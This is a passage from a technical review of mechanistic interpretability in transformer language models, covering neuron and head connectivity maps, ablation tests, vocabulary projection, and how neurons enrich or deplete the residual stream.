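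Wang computed the map for seven models, which took 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B on one consumer GPU. Most neuron pairs in GPT-2 small look random, and the spread of their cosines is within 3% of what would be expected by chance. But far too many pairs have large cosines for chance to explain. The expected number of pairs with an absolute cosine of at least 0.2 is 14, and the actual number is 140,927. At 0.23, the expected number is 0.07 and the actual number is 78,861. Wang calls a pair a wire if its cosine reaches 0.5. GPT-2 small has 2,066 wires, with a maximum cosine of 0.89, and Pythia-6.9B has 1,837 among 133 billion pairs.

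These numbers show that training aligned some neurons with one another, but not that the aligned pairs account for most of the variation in a neuron's input. The 140,927 pairs amount to fewer than four outgoing links per neuron on average, while a neuron in the last layer has 33,792 neurons upstream. At chance level, its squared cosines with all of them add up to about 44. Even ten links with a cosine of 0.3 would add only 0.9. If the upstream neurons had output vectors of equal length and their activations varied equally and independently, the many weak alignments would account for nearly all the variation in the neuron's input.

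Wang also checked whether wired neurons are active together. On ordinary text, the median absolute correlation between the activations of wired pairs was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. The wires therefore connect neurons that are active on ordinary text, but at a correlation of 0.31, one neuron's activity accounts for only about 10% of the variance in the other's. Some of that could come from both neurons responding to the same text rather than from one driving the other.

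Alignment between attention heads differs from chance much more often than alignment between neurons. Through the key route in GPT-2 small, 55% of head pairs align significantly more than random pairs would, and 34% align significantly less. In a randomly initialised model, only about 2% fall into each group. Wang found that, in two Pythia models, the strong alignments appeared within the first thousand training steps. Most of the unusually weak alignments appeared later, which suggests that training also keeps some heads from interfering with each other.

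### Removing what the map connects

Wang used ablation to test whether the map reflects the model's behaviour during in-context copying. In this task, a token from earlier in the prompt recurs, and the model predicts the token that followed it before. Researchers already knew that certain heads, called induction heads, do much of this copying. Wang gave GPT-2 small 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens, and measured how much better the model predicted the second block than the first.

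To find groups of heads, Wang kept only the 1,051 of 28,512 links that stood out from others of the same kind and the same number of layers apart. A standard clustering algorithm then divided the connected heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the induction heads Wang had identified by their behaviour. Replacing the outputs of these 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7% of the model's copying ability. Doing the same to random sets of 30 heads, with the same number of heads in each layer, removed a median of 1.9%.

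This is good evidence that weights can reveal which heads work together. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8% of the ability, so the map also identified other heads that matter. The clustering used no behavioural data, but Wang chose this community for the test because it contained the induction heads, and the functions of the other four remain unknown.

The result also becomes harder to interpret in larger models. It held up well in GPT-2 medium, where a community of 47 heads accounted for 93.4% of the ability and random sets accounted for 2.0%. In Pythia-2.8B, the equivalent community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, which is too many to call a circuit. In GPT-Neo-125M, removing random sets of heads did nearly as much damage as removing the community, so the test provides little evidence about that model.

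The results for neurons were much weaker. Wang ranked neurons by their total coupling to the five induction heads and ablated the highest-ranked ones. In GPT-2 small, removing the top 100 reduced the model's copying ability by 0.6%. Removing the top 1,000, which is 2.7% of all its neurons, reduced it by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random sets. The ranking is therefore informative, but it identifies hundreds of neurons with small effects rather than a few important ones.

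Wang points out that copying is an unfavourable test for neurons because it depends mainly on heads. Four of the five induction heads each rank among the three heads in their layer that neurons feed most weakly. Recalling facts would be a fairer test, since MLP blocks probably contribute more to it. These ablations concern only links from neurons to heads. The map's evidence for links between neurons consists of cosines and correlations, and includes no intervention to show that any of these links affects what the model does.

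### A possible connection and one in use

A virtual weight specifies how much the later neuron's input would change if the earlier neuron were active, so Wang describes the map as charting "potential connectivity, not traffic". The earlier neuron may rarely be active, or may be active only when the later one is too far below its threshold to respond. Another unit may cancel its contribution, or a layer in between may erase it.

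A neuron's output vector can align strongly with the input vector of a neuron it can't feed. Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, compared the input and output vectors of all the neurons in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J. For most layers, the strongest alignments were within the layer itself, although one would expect them to be with the next few layers. Neurons in the same layer can't feed each other because they all read the stream before any of them writes to it. Many of these alignments were between the input and output vectors of a single neuron, so they show that the neuron strengthens or erases what it reads, rather than how it connects to other neurons.

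Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, compared weights with activity more directly, using attention heads. For each pair of heads, they used the weights to calculate the strength of the connection, adding up the query, key and value routes. They then ran the model on a large sample of text and measured how closely the sizes of the two heads' outputs rose and fell together, after removing the part that the overall size of the stream could explain. If strong connections led to shared activity, the two measures should correlate across pairs.

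The overall correlation was close to zero in all three models: −0.03 in GPT-2 small, 0.00 in Pythia-160M and 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B. It varied somewhat with depth. In GPT-2 small it was 0.20 in both the middle and the last third of the layers. In Pythia-160M it was 0.40 in the first third and slightly negative in the last. In Llama it fell from 0.17 in the first third to 0.01 in the last. Even a correlation of 0.40 would leave most of the variation in activity unexplained.

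This seems to conflict with Wang's result for wired neurons, but the two studies asked different questions. Wang compared 2,066 extreme pairs with random ones, while Li and colleagues looked at all pairs of heads, most of which have no such extreme alignment. Their activity measure is also crude. It records how much a head writes but not in which direction, and two heads may be active together only because they receive the same input. A head can also depend on another without their outputs growing and shrinking together. So the low correlations don't prove that most strong connections are idle. They do mean that we can't tell from the weights alone which heads will be active together. (Virtual weights between learned features raise the same problem, and researchers call the large ones that do nothing useful interference weights.)

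### Adding activity to the weights

Knittel and Pfister tested whether a neuron depends on the units that their relevance score ranks highest. They tested every neuron in four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a newer model with gated neurons. They estimated the average and variance of each unit's activation from one sample of varied text. For each target neuron, they kept the embeddings and the real activations of the top-ranked units, replaced all other units' activations with their averages, and recomputed the target's pre-activation on new text.

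The recomputed pre-activations correlated strongly with the real ones when at least 10% of the upstream units were retained. The researchers also tested whether the recomputed values could predict when a neuron was clearly active (activation above 0.5). AUROC was above 0.9 in most layers, even with only 5% of the units retained. Results for Qwen were less consistent, and its middle layers did noticeably worse than its early and late ones.

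This result is better than one might expect, given how many overlapping features the stream carries. But the test is somewhat lenient because it uses Z from the unmodified model, so the units that Knittel and Pfister replaced with averages can still affect the target through Z. For Qwen, this part of the study also covered only the gate, not the second factor that multiplies it.

In the middle layer of each model, keeping a random 25% of the units gave an AUROC of only about 0.7 to 0.86. Ranking units by variance alone, which selects the same ones for every target, also did markedly worse than the full score. Ranking them by virtual weight alone did nearly as well as the full score in GPT-2 small, large and XL, though not in GPT-2 medium or Qwen. So the reversal in the example with neurons A and C can happen, but it seems to make little difference overall in three of the five models, which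 is encouraging for maps like Wang's. Knittel and Pfister suggest that units in those three models vary by more similar amounts, so the weights largely determine the ranking.

Random selection is a weak baseline, however. If virtual weights were drawn at random from a bell curve and all units varied equally and independently, the largest 5% of weights would still account for about 28% of the variance in a neuron's pre-activation, while a random 5% would account for 5%. Part of the advantage therefore comes from sorting by size, and would exist even if training had not made connections sparse.

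### Masking the whole model

Testing one neuron at a time says little about whether the model would still work if every neuron lost most of its inputs. Small errors in early layers could grow as later layers build on them. Knittel and Pfister therefore applied the masks to all neurons in all layers at once and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. (The masks covered only the inputs to MLP blocks, so attention heads could still read everything.)

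Perplexity barely changed when they removed a moderate share of the lowest-ranked inputs, but removing a random 25% noticeably worsened it. As they removed more, the relevance ranking gradually lost its advantage over ranking by variance alone, which amounts to ordinary pruning. It lost this advantage between 10% and 5% of inputs retained for GPT-2 small and medium, at around 15% for GPT-2 large and XL, and between 25% and 15% for Qwen.

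The results for larger and newer models are less encouraging than the headline figure of 5%. Larger GPT-2 models needed a larger share of their inputs, and they also have more inputs. Qwen needed the largest share, but its test was harder because the researchers masked the inputs to both factors of its gated neurons. They tested no models above 1.5 billion parameters, so it remains unclear whether the trend continues in models of current size.

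Perplexity is also an average over all kinds of text, so a model could lose a rare skill without its perplexity changing much. Knittel and Pfister stress that their method finds sufficient inputs, not necessary ones, and that a better ranking might find smaller sets. Their percentages are therefore upper bounds on how many inputs a neuron needs.

### When inputs matter jointly

The effect of one input can depend on another, which a ranking with a separate score for each input doesn't capture. Contributions to the pre-activation add, so this dependence comes from the nonlinearity. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of −1 and two upstream units contribute 0.75 each. With both present, the pre-activation is 0.5 and the neuron is active, but removing either one lowers it to −0.25 and turns the neuron off. Ablating each unit in turn would therefore credit each with 0.5, for a total of 1, which is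 twice the neuron's actual activation.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of this. When two small changes enter the same component, their joint effect on the model's output differs from the sum of their separate effects by an amount that depends on both changes and on how the output curves at that point. This difference would be zero if the output were linear in the component, but networks contain nonlinearities nearly everywhere.

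Wang ablated a head in the copying community that attends to the previous token and is the strongest writer into the keys of every induction head. Ablating it alone removed only 1.9% of GPT-2 small's copying ability. Ablating the community's 24 other non-induction heads removed 13.5%, but ablating all 25 together removed 72.9%. Ablating the head and the other 24 separately therefore badly underestimates their contribution, probably because each can partly make up for the loss of the other.

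It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Tan and colleagues trained a neural network to identify the circuit in small transformers built so that the correct answer was known. One version of the network could combine information about neighbouring connections, while the other had to judge each connection separately. Their median AUROCs on 16 new cases were 0.946 and 0.926, respectively. Judging connections separately worked nearly as well, though these transformers are artificial and may contain less redundancy than GPT-2. Circuit tracing, which scores connections on one prompt at a time, at least measures them under the conditions in which they operate.

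### Two thousand inputs

Even 5% of a neuron's possible inputs can be thousands of units. A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small comes after 11 MLP blocks with 3,072 neurons each and 12 attention blocks with 768 units each. It therefore has 33,792 + 9,216 = 43,008 possible inputs, of which 5% is about 2,150 and 10% is about 4,300. A last-layer neuron in GPT-2 XL has 377,600 possible inputs, and 15% of them, the level at which the ranking lost its advantage in the whole-model test, is about 57,000.

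A list of 2,150 inputs is too long to serve as an explanation, since going through it for a single neuron would take about 36 hours at one minute per input. The car detector in InceptionV1 was convincing because its main inputs fell into two groups, windows above and wheels below. The inputs of a language-model neuron may also fall into a few groups, but the masking test can't show this because it measures only how well the selected inputs work together. Good fidelity with 2,150 inputs also doesn't mean that the top ten would give even a rough account of the neuron.

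The list for any single token is much shorter, because most neurons are inactive most of the time. Knittel and Pfister silenced all upstream activations outside the top 5% of each layer and found that their results hardly changed. If 5% of the 2,150 selected inputs are active on a given token, that leaves about 110. The true number may be higher, because the score is higher for units whose activations vary a lot. A person could look through 110 inputs, but they would explain only the neuron's activation on that token, because the next token may involve a different set.

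Knittel and Pfister found that neurons tend to depend disproportionately on the layers just before them. Some layers supply inputs to much of the rest of the network, while in GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 XL and Qwen the first attention layer supplies almost none. These patterns narrow the search, but they don't reveal what any input means. Each of the 2,150 inputs is a neuron or an attention unit, possibly with several meanings, and most have thousands of inputs of their own.

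This regress stops quickly only in the first layer. A first-layer neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 upstream units, all from attention, and keeping 1% of these (about 8) reduced fidelity only mildly. The neuron's pre-activation comes mostly from the embeddings of the current token and its position. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, and therefore a virtual weight to the neuron, so a list of the tokens with the largest weights describes much of what feeds it.

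## Describing a neuron by what it writes

A list of tokens can describe what any neuron writes, just as one can describe what feeds a first-layer neuron. The unembedding has a column for every token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of a neuron's output vector with one of these columns is the virtual weight from the neuron to that token's logit. Unlike a weight between two neurons, this weight connects the neuron to a token, which people can already read.

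### From an output vector to a list of tokens

Researchers call this calculation vocabulary projection. Suppose a neuron has the output vector (1, 0, −2) and the model has only four tokens:

| Token | Unembedding column | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| ski | (0.5, 0.2, −1) | 2.5 |
| snow | (1, 0, −0.5) | 2 |
| the | (0.1, 1, 0) | 0.1 |
| beach | (−1, 0.3, 0.5) | −2 |

At an activation of 0.666, the neuron raises the logit of "ski" by about 1.67 and lowers that of "beach" by about 1.33, ignoring the final normalisation. Most people would label it a winter sports neuron. If the neuron is gated, its activation can also be negative, and at −0.666 it lowers "ski" and raises "beach" by the same amounts. For gated neurons, the tokens at the bottom of the list therefore matter as much as those at the top.

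Mor Geva and colleagues developed this approach in two papers, from 2021 and 2022, that described an MLP block as a key-value memory. A neuron's input vector is a key that matches certain contexts, and its output vector is the value it adds when the key matches. When Geva and colleagues projected the values onto the vocabulary, many promoted a small set of related tokens. These tokens also fit the key's matching contexts far more often than chance would predict.

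Later work sorted neurons by how their effects are spread across tokens. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and others described prediction neurons, which strongly raise the scores of a few tokens and barely affect the rest, and suppression neurons, which strongly lower the scores of a few. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) gives a clear example of suppression. After a prompt ending "we could conceivably give", a model gave the token "fractions" a probability of 0.21. When the researchers removed two neurons in layer 29, the probability rose to 0.74.

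Entropy neurons, another family from 2024, show what vocabulary projection can miss. Their output vectors are unusually long but point in directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero, so no token in their lists has a large weight. They act through the final normalisation instead. A long vector makes the whole stream larger, so the normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logits move closer together. This makes the model less certain without favouring any token. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first has a probability of 0.88. Doubling the divisor changes the logits to 2 and 1, and the probability falls to 0.73.

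Ablation supports this account. *INTRYGUE* (2026) replaced the activations of 30 entropy neurons with their averages while models answered questions. This made the models' predictions consistently more certain, but doing the same to 50 random neurons in the same layer had almost no effect.

### Splitting a vector into channels

Many neurons have lists that mix several subjects or have no obvious subject at all. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to separate the subjects using only the weights. Their method, ROTATE, relies on kurtosis, a measure of how far a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values. If z is a token's logit in the neuron's list, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the logits, then

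kurtosis = average of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. If a neuron raises 1% of tokens equally and leaves the others alone, its kurtosis is about 95. If it raises a second, unrelated 1% as well, its kurtosis falls to about 45. Searching near the neuron's vector for directions with higher kurtosis could therefore separate the two groups.

Starting from a weight vector w, ROTATE uses gradient descent to find a vector v of the same length that minimises

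loss = −λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's list) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term favours a list with a few extreme tokens, and the second keeps v close to the original vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call the result a vocabulary channel. They then mask the channel's most extreme tokens before searching again, and repeat this 50 times. Without the masking, repeated searches kept returning to the same direction. Together, the 50 channels reconstruct the original vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

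Part of the evidence for kurtosis comes from neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that earlier researchers had identified as representing a single concept. The median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo. Kurtosis is also close to zero before training and rises sharply early on, so it reflects something the model learns. But the researchers had noticed the single-concept neurons because their vocabulary projections were clear, and kurtosis is a measure of those projections, so the high scores are unsurprising. They also don't show that every direction with high kurtosis has a meaning.

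Avrahamy and colleagues therefore tested the channels on text. For the input side, they applied ROTATE to gate vectors. A language model described each channel, and they used another prompt to generate 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that did not. The description passed if the neuron responded significantly more strongly to the first 40. Between 46% and 71% of descriptions passed, depending on the model and layer. For SAE features chosen for their alignment with the neuron's weights, the best pass rates were 34% to 49%. Random descriptions passed 17% to 25% of the time. The SAEs were trained to reconstruct the residual stream rather than to decompose neurons, so this isn't a general test of SAEs.

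They also removed single channels from a neuron's gate vector. For each text, removing the channel that aligned best with the stream brought the neuron's activation close to zero, while removing a different channel left it almost unchanged. Some drop is expected, because the best-aligned channel is likely to contribute a lot to the dot product. But one channel out of 50 accounted for nearly all of the activation, which suggests that the neuron's separate meanings rarely operate together on the input side.

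A neuron can respond to one of its input meanings at a time, but whenever it is active it writes its whole output vector, including every channel. Avrahamy and colleagues fed output vectors into the model with a prompt designed to get it to put them into words. Removing a channel reduced the frequency of that channel's tokens by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel from the same neuron increased the frequency of the first channel's tokens by 14% to 24% on average, though the effect varied widely.

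ROTATE finds channels without using any text, and it took about 3.8 hours on one GPU to process a layer of Gemma-2-2B. Describing the channels does require text, because the labelling model saw the texts that activated each channel most as well as its top tokens. For whole neurons, descriptions built from channels did best on moderately strong activations, where a language model preferred them to descriptions from an elaborate activation-based method in 63% to 69% of comparisons. On the strongest activations, they nearly tied with a simpler method that combined activating texts with vocabulary projection. So splitting the weights seems to add most for moderately strong activations, where the usual practice of collecting a neuron's most activating texts provides the least evidence.

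### Comparing output with input

A list of tokens describes what a neuron adds, but not whether the stream already contained it. To find out, one can compare the neuron's output vector with its input vector. Suppose the stream is (3, 0), and a ReLU neuron has the input vector (1, 0) and the output vector (−0.5, 0). Its activation is 3, so it adds (−1.5, 0) and leaves the stream at (1.5, 0). The neuron has removed half of what it detected, which Gerstner and Schütze call depletion. With the output vector (0.5, 0), the same neuron would have increased the stream to (4.5, 0), which they call enrichment.

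For gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze compare the output vector v with both the linear input vector u and the gate vector g. They count two vectors as aligned if their cosine is at least 0.5, and as opposed if it is at most −0.5. This gives six classes:

| Class | Output vector v and linear input u | Output vector v and gate g |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | aligned | aligned or opposed |
| Conditional enrichment | aligned | neither |
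| Depletion | opposed | aligned or opposed |
| Conditional depletion | opposed | neither |
| Proportional change | neither | aligned or opposed |
| Orthogonal output | neither | neither |

The sign of the cosine between v and the gate vector g doesn't matter, because it depends partly on an arbitrary choice of signs for u and v. Reversing both u and v flips this cosine but leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, since (−u · x) × (−v) equals (u · x) × v. The cosine between u and v stays the same.

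In conditional enrichment, the gate detects one thing, while u and v both represent another. For example, a neuron might add more "review" to the stream when a verb is likely to come next. In proportional change, the neuron alters the direction its gate detects, by an amount that depends on what u reads. A neuron with orthogonal output writes something largely unrelated to either input, as we would expect from a neuron that detects "Eiffel" and promotes "Paris".

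Across 12 models, Gerstner and Schütze found that enrichment neurons dominate in the early-middle layers and that later layers tend more towards depletion. They suggest that enrichment neurons help models recall facts by filling out the representation of a concept, such as a person's name, before later layers extract the answer. The threshold for enrichment is consistent with this, because an enrichment neuron can add more that is new than it repeats. At a cosine of 0.5, an output vector of length 1 has a component of 0.5 along the input direction and 0.87 at right angles to it.

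The threshold is also far above the chance level, which is about 0.02 in Gemma-2-2B. Kearney similarly found that neurons in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J often have aligned input and output vectors. Gerstner, AlQuabeh, Inui and Schütze returned to the subject in *Weakening Neurons* (2026), which sorts neurons in gated models into strengthening and weakening ones. To allow for chance, they compare each neuron's cosine with those of mismatched pairs of vectors. The phrase "outsize influence" in the paper's subtitle refers to the weakening neurons.

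### Shuffling the pairs

Each neuron's input vector and output vector are stored under the same index. Shuffling the pairs would not change any statistic calculated from the input vectors alone or the output vectors alone. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) tested whether training pairs particular input vectors with particular output vectors. They trained ungated models of 29, 124 and 405 million parameters, using several random starting points for each size, and also measured released models such as Pythia and OLMo-1B.

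They begin with what they call a neuron's effective reader, the gradient of its activation with respect to the stream. This vector specifies how the activation would change after a small change in each dimension of the stream. It takes into account the slope of the nonlinearity and the effect of normalisation, so it varies between inputs. Oh and colleagues average it over a sample of text and define

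pairing coordinate = average effective reader · output vector

The neuron is opposed if the coordinate is negative, meaning that it tends to counteract increases in what it reads, and amplifying if the coordinate is positive. In the depletion example, suppose the ReLU neuron is active on half of all inputs. Its effective reader is (1, 0) when it is active and (0, 0) when it isn't, so the average is (0.5, 0) and the coordinate is 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.25. When the first dimension rises by a small amount, the neuron cancels a quarter of the increase on average.

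The test itself concerns the block as a whole. Let J be the table whose entry J(i, j) is how much more the block adds to dimension i when dimension j rises slightly. Oh and colleagues compute

symmetry score = sum of J(i, j) × J(j, i) / sum of J(i, j)²

with both sums over all i and j. Suppose one neuron reads dimension 1 and writes −1 to it, while another reads dimension 2 and writes +1 to it. The only non-zero entries are J(1, 1) = −1 and J(2, 2) = 1, so the score is 2/2 = 1. If the neurons swap output vectors, the entries become J(2, 1) = 1 and J(1, 2) = −1, and the score is −2/2 = −1. The same four vectors give opposite scores, depending on how they are paired.

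For each trained model, Oh and colleagues shuffled the output vectors within every block 999 times. The unshuffled score was higher than all 999 shuffled scores, while an untrained model's score fell within the shuffled range. This is strong evidence that training pairs the vectors. But in the middle blocks, only about a third of the symmetry came from neurons whose own input and output vectors align. The rest came from pairs of neurons that each read what the other writes, so the symmetry is a property of the block as well as of individual neurons.

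In the 405-million-parameter models, 83.2% of neurons were opposed, compared with half before training. Among the 16 neurons in each block with the largest coordinates in absolute value, 98.5% were opposed. The opposition appeared within the first few percent of training, while the coordinates were still small. It did not appear when the researchers trained small models on the same tokens in random order, so it depends on the order of tokens in real text, not just on how common each one is.

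In a further experiment on how the pairs form, Oh and colleagues shuffled the output vectors partway through training and then let training continue. Each output vector gradually turned towards the one previously paired with its new input vector, while the input vectors barely moved. After the earlier shuffles, the model's loss returned to normal even though the output vectors only reached a cosine of about 0.5 with the ones they had replaced. Training reliably creates such pairs, but a model can do equally well with a different set.

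Oh and colleagues leave open why it favours opposition. One possible reason is that the neurons clear used information out of the stream, as Elhage and colleagues proposed. Reversing the output vectors of opposed neurons shifted the model's predictions towards common tokens, so the opposition does affect behaviour.

### Why gated models have different signs

These results look like the reverse of Gerstner and Schütze's. In the ungated models, early blocks consisted almost entirely of opposed neurons, and amplifying neurons first appeared around the middle blocks. In the gated models, enrichment came first and depletion later.

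Part of the explanation is that the sign of the weights means something different in a gated neuron. In an ungated neuron, the effective reader is the input vector multiplied by the slope of the nonlinearity, which is positive on average for nearly every neuron. The weights alone therefore show whether the neuron is opposed, and in Oh and colleagues' two larger sizes of ungated model they gave the same answer as the pairing coordinate for 96% to 99% of neurons. In a gated neuron, the effective reader is

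Swish(g · x) × u + (u · x) × (slope of Swish at g · x) × g

The first term multiplies u by the value of the gate. Swish is slightly negative for negative inputs, so if the gate is closed most of the time, its average value can be negative. The average reader then points away from u.

Suppose a neuron has u = (1, 0), g = (0, 1) and v = (0.5, 0). By its weights, it shows conditional enrichment. When the stream is (3, 2), the gate's value is Swish(2) = 1.76, the activation is 5.28 and the neuron adds (2.64, 0). When the stream is (3, −1), the gate's value is Swish(−1) = −0.27, the activation is −0.81 and the neuron adds (−0.40, 0), which weakens the component that u reads. If the gate's input is −1 on nine tokens out of ten and 2 on the tenth, its average value is 0.9 × −0.27 + 0.1 × 1.76, or about −0.07. The second term of the effective reader points along g, at right angles to v, so it adds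 nothing to the pairing coordinate, which is therefore about −0.03. Oh and colleagues would class the neuron as opposed.

Both descriptions are correct, because the neuron usually weakens its input a little and occasionally strengthens it a lot. The weights seem better here for explaining what the neuron contributes when it matters, while the pairing coordinate better describes the block's average response.

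This happens in OLMo-1B, which is gated. In its first blocks, the weights suggest amplification, but the strongest neurons have negative pairing coordinates. Other differences probably contribute too. The 83.2% figure includes neurons that are only slightly negative, many of which would fall into Gerstner and Schütze's orthogonal class. The ungated models that Oh and colleagues trained are also much smaller than most models in use.

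### Direct and indirect effects

A neuron can affect the output directly, through the residual stream to the unembedding, or indirectly, through later attention heads and MLP blocks that respond to what it wrote. Vocabulary projection measures the direct effect.

Suppose an early neuron adds (2, 0) to a stream that would otherwise be (1, 0), and the depletion neuron from before comes after it. The stream is (3, 0) when it reaches the depletion neuron and (1.5, 0) afterwards. Without the early neuron, it would be (1, 0) and then (0.5, 0). If the logit for "snow" equals the first number in the stream, the early neuron's direct effect on it is 2, but its total effect is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so its indirect effect is −1. Indirect effects can also be positive, or change the logits of tokens that aren't in the neuron's own list.

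To find out which kind of effect is more common, Oh and colleagues classified every neuron in their 405-million-parameter models by the contexts that activated it, its effect on its own reader and on later ones, and its effect on the logits. About seven in ten neurons pushed against their own input and passed their contribution on to the next blocks, while moving the logits by less than a quarter of the gap between the top two tokens. One in twelve moved the logits by more than that, and five-sixths of these were in the last quarter of the model. Most of the remaining neurons had a smaller effect on the logits.

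Oh and colleagues conclude that vocabulary projection describes only about one neuron in twelve. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the number depends on the threshold they chose and many small effects can add up to a large one. But their result is a good reason not to treat the token list of a neuron in an early or middle layer as an account of what the neuron does. They also found that later blocks gradually reduce contributions. After four blocks, a contribution retains about three-fifths of what the stream alone would have preserved, and after twelve blocks it retains about one-fifth. This is a steady loss of about 12% per block.

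One way to include the later layers is to estimate their average response. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced for reading intermediate layers, does this. A Jacobian is a table of how each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The researchers compute one for the layers between some point in the model and the end, average it over many token positions, and apply it before the unembedding:

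predicted change in logits = unembedding × average Jacobian × v

In the example with "snow", the Jacobian of the later layer is 0.5 along the first dimension whenever the depletion neuron is active, so the J-lens would correctly predict an effect of 1 rather than 2. In real models, the response varies between contexts, so the average can be misleading. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group and learns how much weight to give each one. The weighting mostly discards groups that give poor readings.

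Shone and Dunlap (2026) applied the J-lens to the output vectors of neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name. The neuron promotes "John" only when its activation is negative, so a researcher who looked only at positive activations would have missed this. The neuron makes the same contribution in these two cases, although its contexts make it seem to combine unrelated subjects.

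This appears to be common. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used output vectors to steer models and found that they worked about as well as trained methods. That is better evidence than a readable list, because it shows that adding the vector has the expected effect. But the J-lens describes effects in terms of tokens, so it is poorly suited to neurons such as entropy neurons, which lower the model's confidence without promoting any word.

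### Checking a description by ablation

Researchers can use a description of what a neuron writes to predict what should change if they remove it. Removing one neuron usually changes little, so they ablate small groups. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery* ablated one of the communities it identified, a group of six neurons that help a model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel sound. The researchers sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an" without checking whether the six neurons were active on them.

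Removing the six neurons substantially changed the model's predictions. The researchers then kept those six, along with four neurons that are always active, and removed all the others in the same six layers. This largely preserved the predictions, even though only 10 of 86,016 neurons remained. Removing the six as well, leaving only the always-active four, changed the probabilities by 0.38 on average, so the earlier result can't be explained by the MLP blocks in these layers being unimportant. However, choosing a word after "an" is an unusually narrow task, and most behaviours probably depend on more neurons.

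One can also choose neurons by comparing their output vectors with something other than tokens. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how a Llama model adds numbers, and selected neurons in layer 18 that write strongly into a small set of directions carrying the answer. These made up 0.2% of the layer's neurons. Ablating the rest of the layer's neurons reduced accuracy on addition only from 95% to 86%. The other layers remained intact, so this identifies only the neurons that matter within one step of the calculation.

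Replacing activations with those from another prompt is sometimes more informative than removing them. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examined neurons that promote a new answer or suppress the original one when a prompt contains a negation. Restoring 256 of the 353,280 neurons made the original answer about 57 times as likely and the alternative about one-twelfth as likely. This shifted a normalised measure of the gap between the two answers by 24.7%, compared with 0.1% for matched random neurons. The selected neurons clearly matter, but much of the effect must come from elsewhere in the model. The important neurons also vary by subject, as the top 256 for individual types of question overlapped with the overall 256 by only 21.5% on average.

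The broadest ablations test how many neurons need a description. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks ("experts") on each token. On each forward pass, they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They argue that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme. If so, describing those activations would be enough for most purposes.

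That model may be unusually favourable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%. Despite this smaller share, the largest model needs about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest. The post also notes that Tigges and colleagues left Qwen's shared expert, which runs on every token, untouched.

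### When later layers compensate

Removing a neuron can have a much smaller effect than its contribution suggests. In the example with "snow", removing the early neuron takes 2 out of the stream but lowers the logit by only 1, because the depletion neuron removes half of whatever reaches it and so now removes 1 less. This compensation doesn't require any mechanism that detects the damage. If most neurons remove part of their input, as in Oh and colleagues' models, it should be very common.

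Normalisation can produce a similar effect, because removing a large contribution makes the stream smaller, so rescaling enlarges the other contributions. Models also often contain backup units that do more of a task when the main ones are missing. This would explain why Wang's ablation of a single attention head did so little damage until the other heads in its group were also removed.

A weak result from a single ablation therefore doesn't show that a neuron does nothing. To measure its direct effect, researchers can remove it while holding later activations at their original values, but this leaves out its effects through later layers. They can instead ablate the neuron together with the units likely to compensate for it. That requires knowing which units those are, and removing many at once may push the model into states that never occur in normal use, where damage is harder to interpret.

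Facts seem to have this kind of redundancy. Shone and Dunlap found that you usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. They also found that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so describing each one is still useful even when no single neuron is necessary.

Some units have no substitute. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking three neurons in a model with 72 billion parameters raised its perplexity by up to 20 orders of magnitude and destroyed its ability to produce language. (The paper counts over 1.1 billion neurons in that model, about one for every 65 parameters. A hidden unit of an MLP block has thousands of weights, so these must be units of a different kind.) The damage appeared abruptly instead of growing as the researchers masked more neurons. This shows that the model can't run without those three units,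 but it reveals little about what they represent, because every ability fails at once.

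## Tracing circuits of neurons, and the direct comparison with sparse autoencoders

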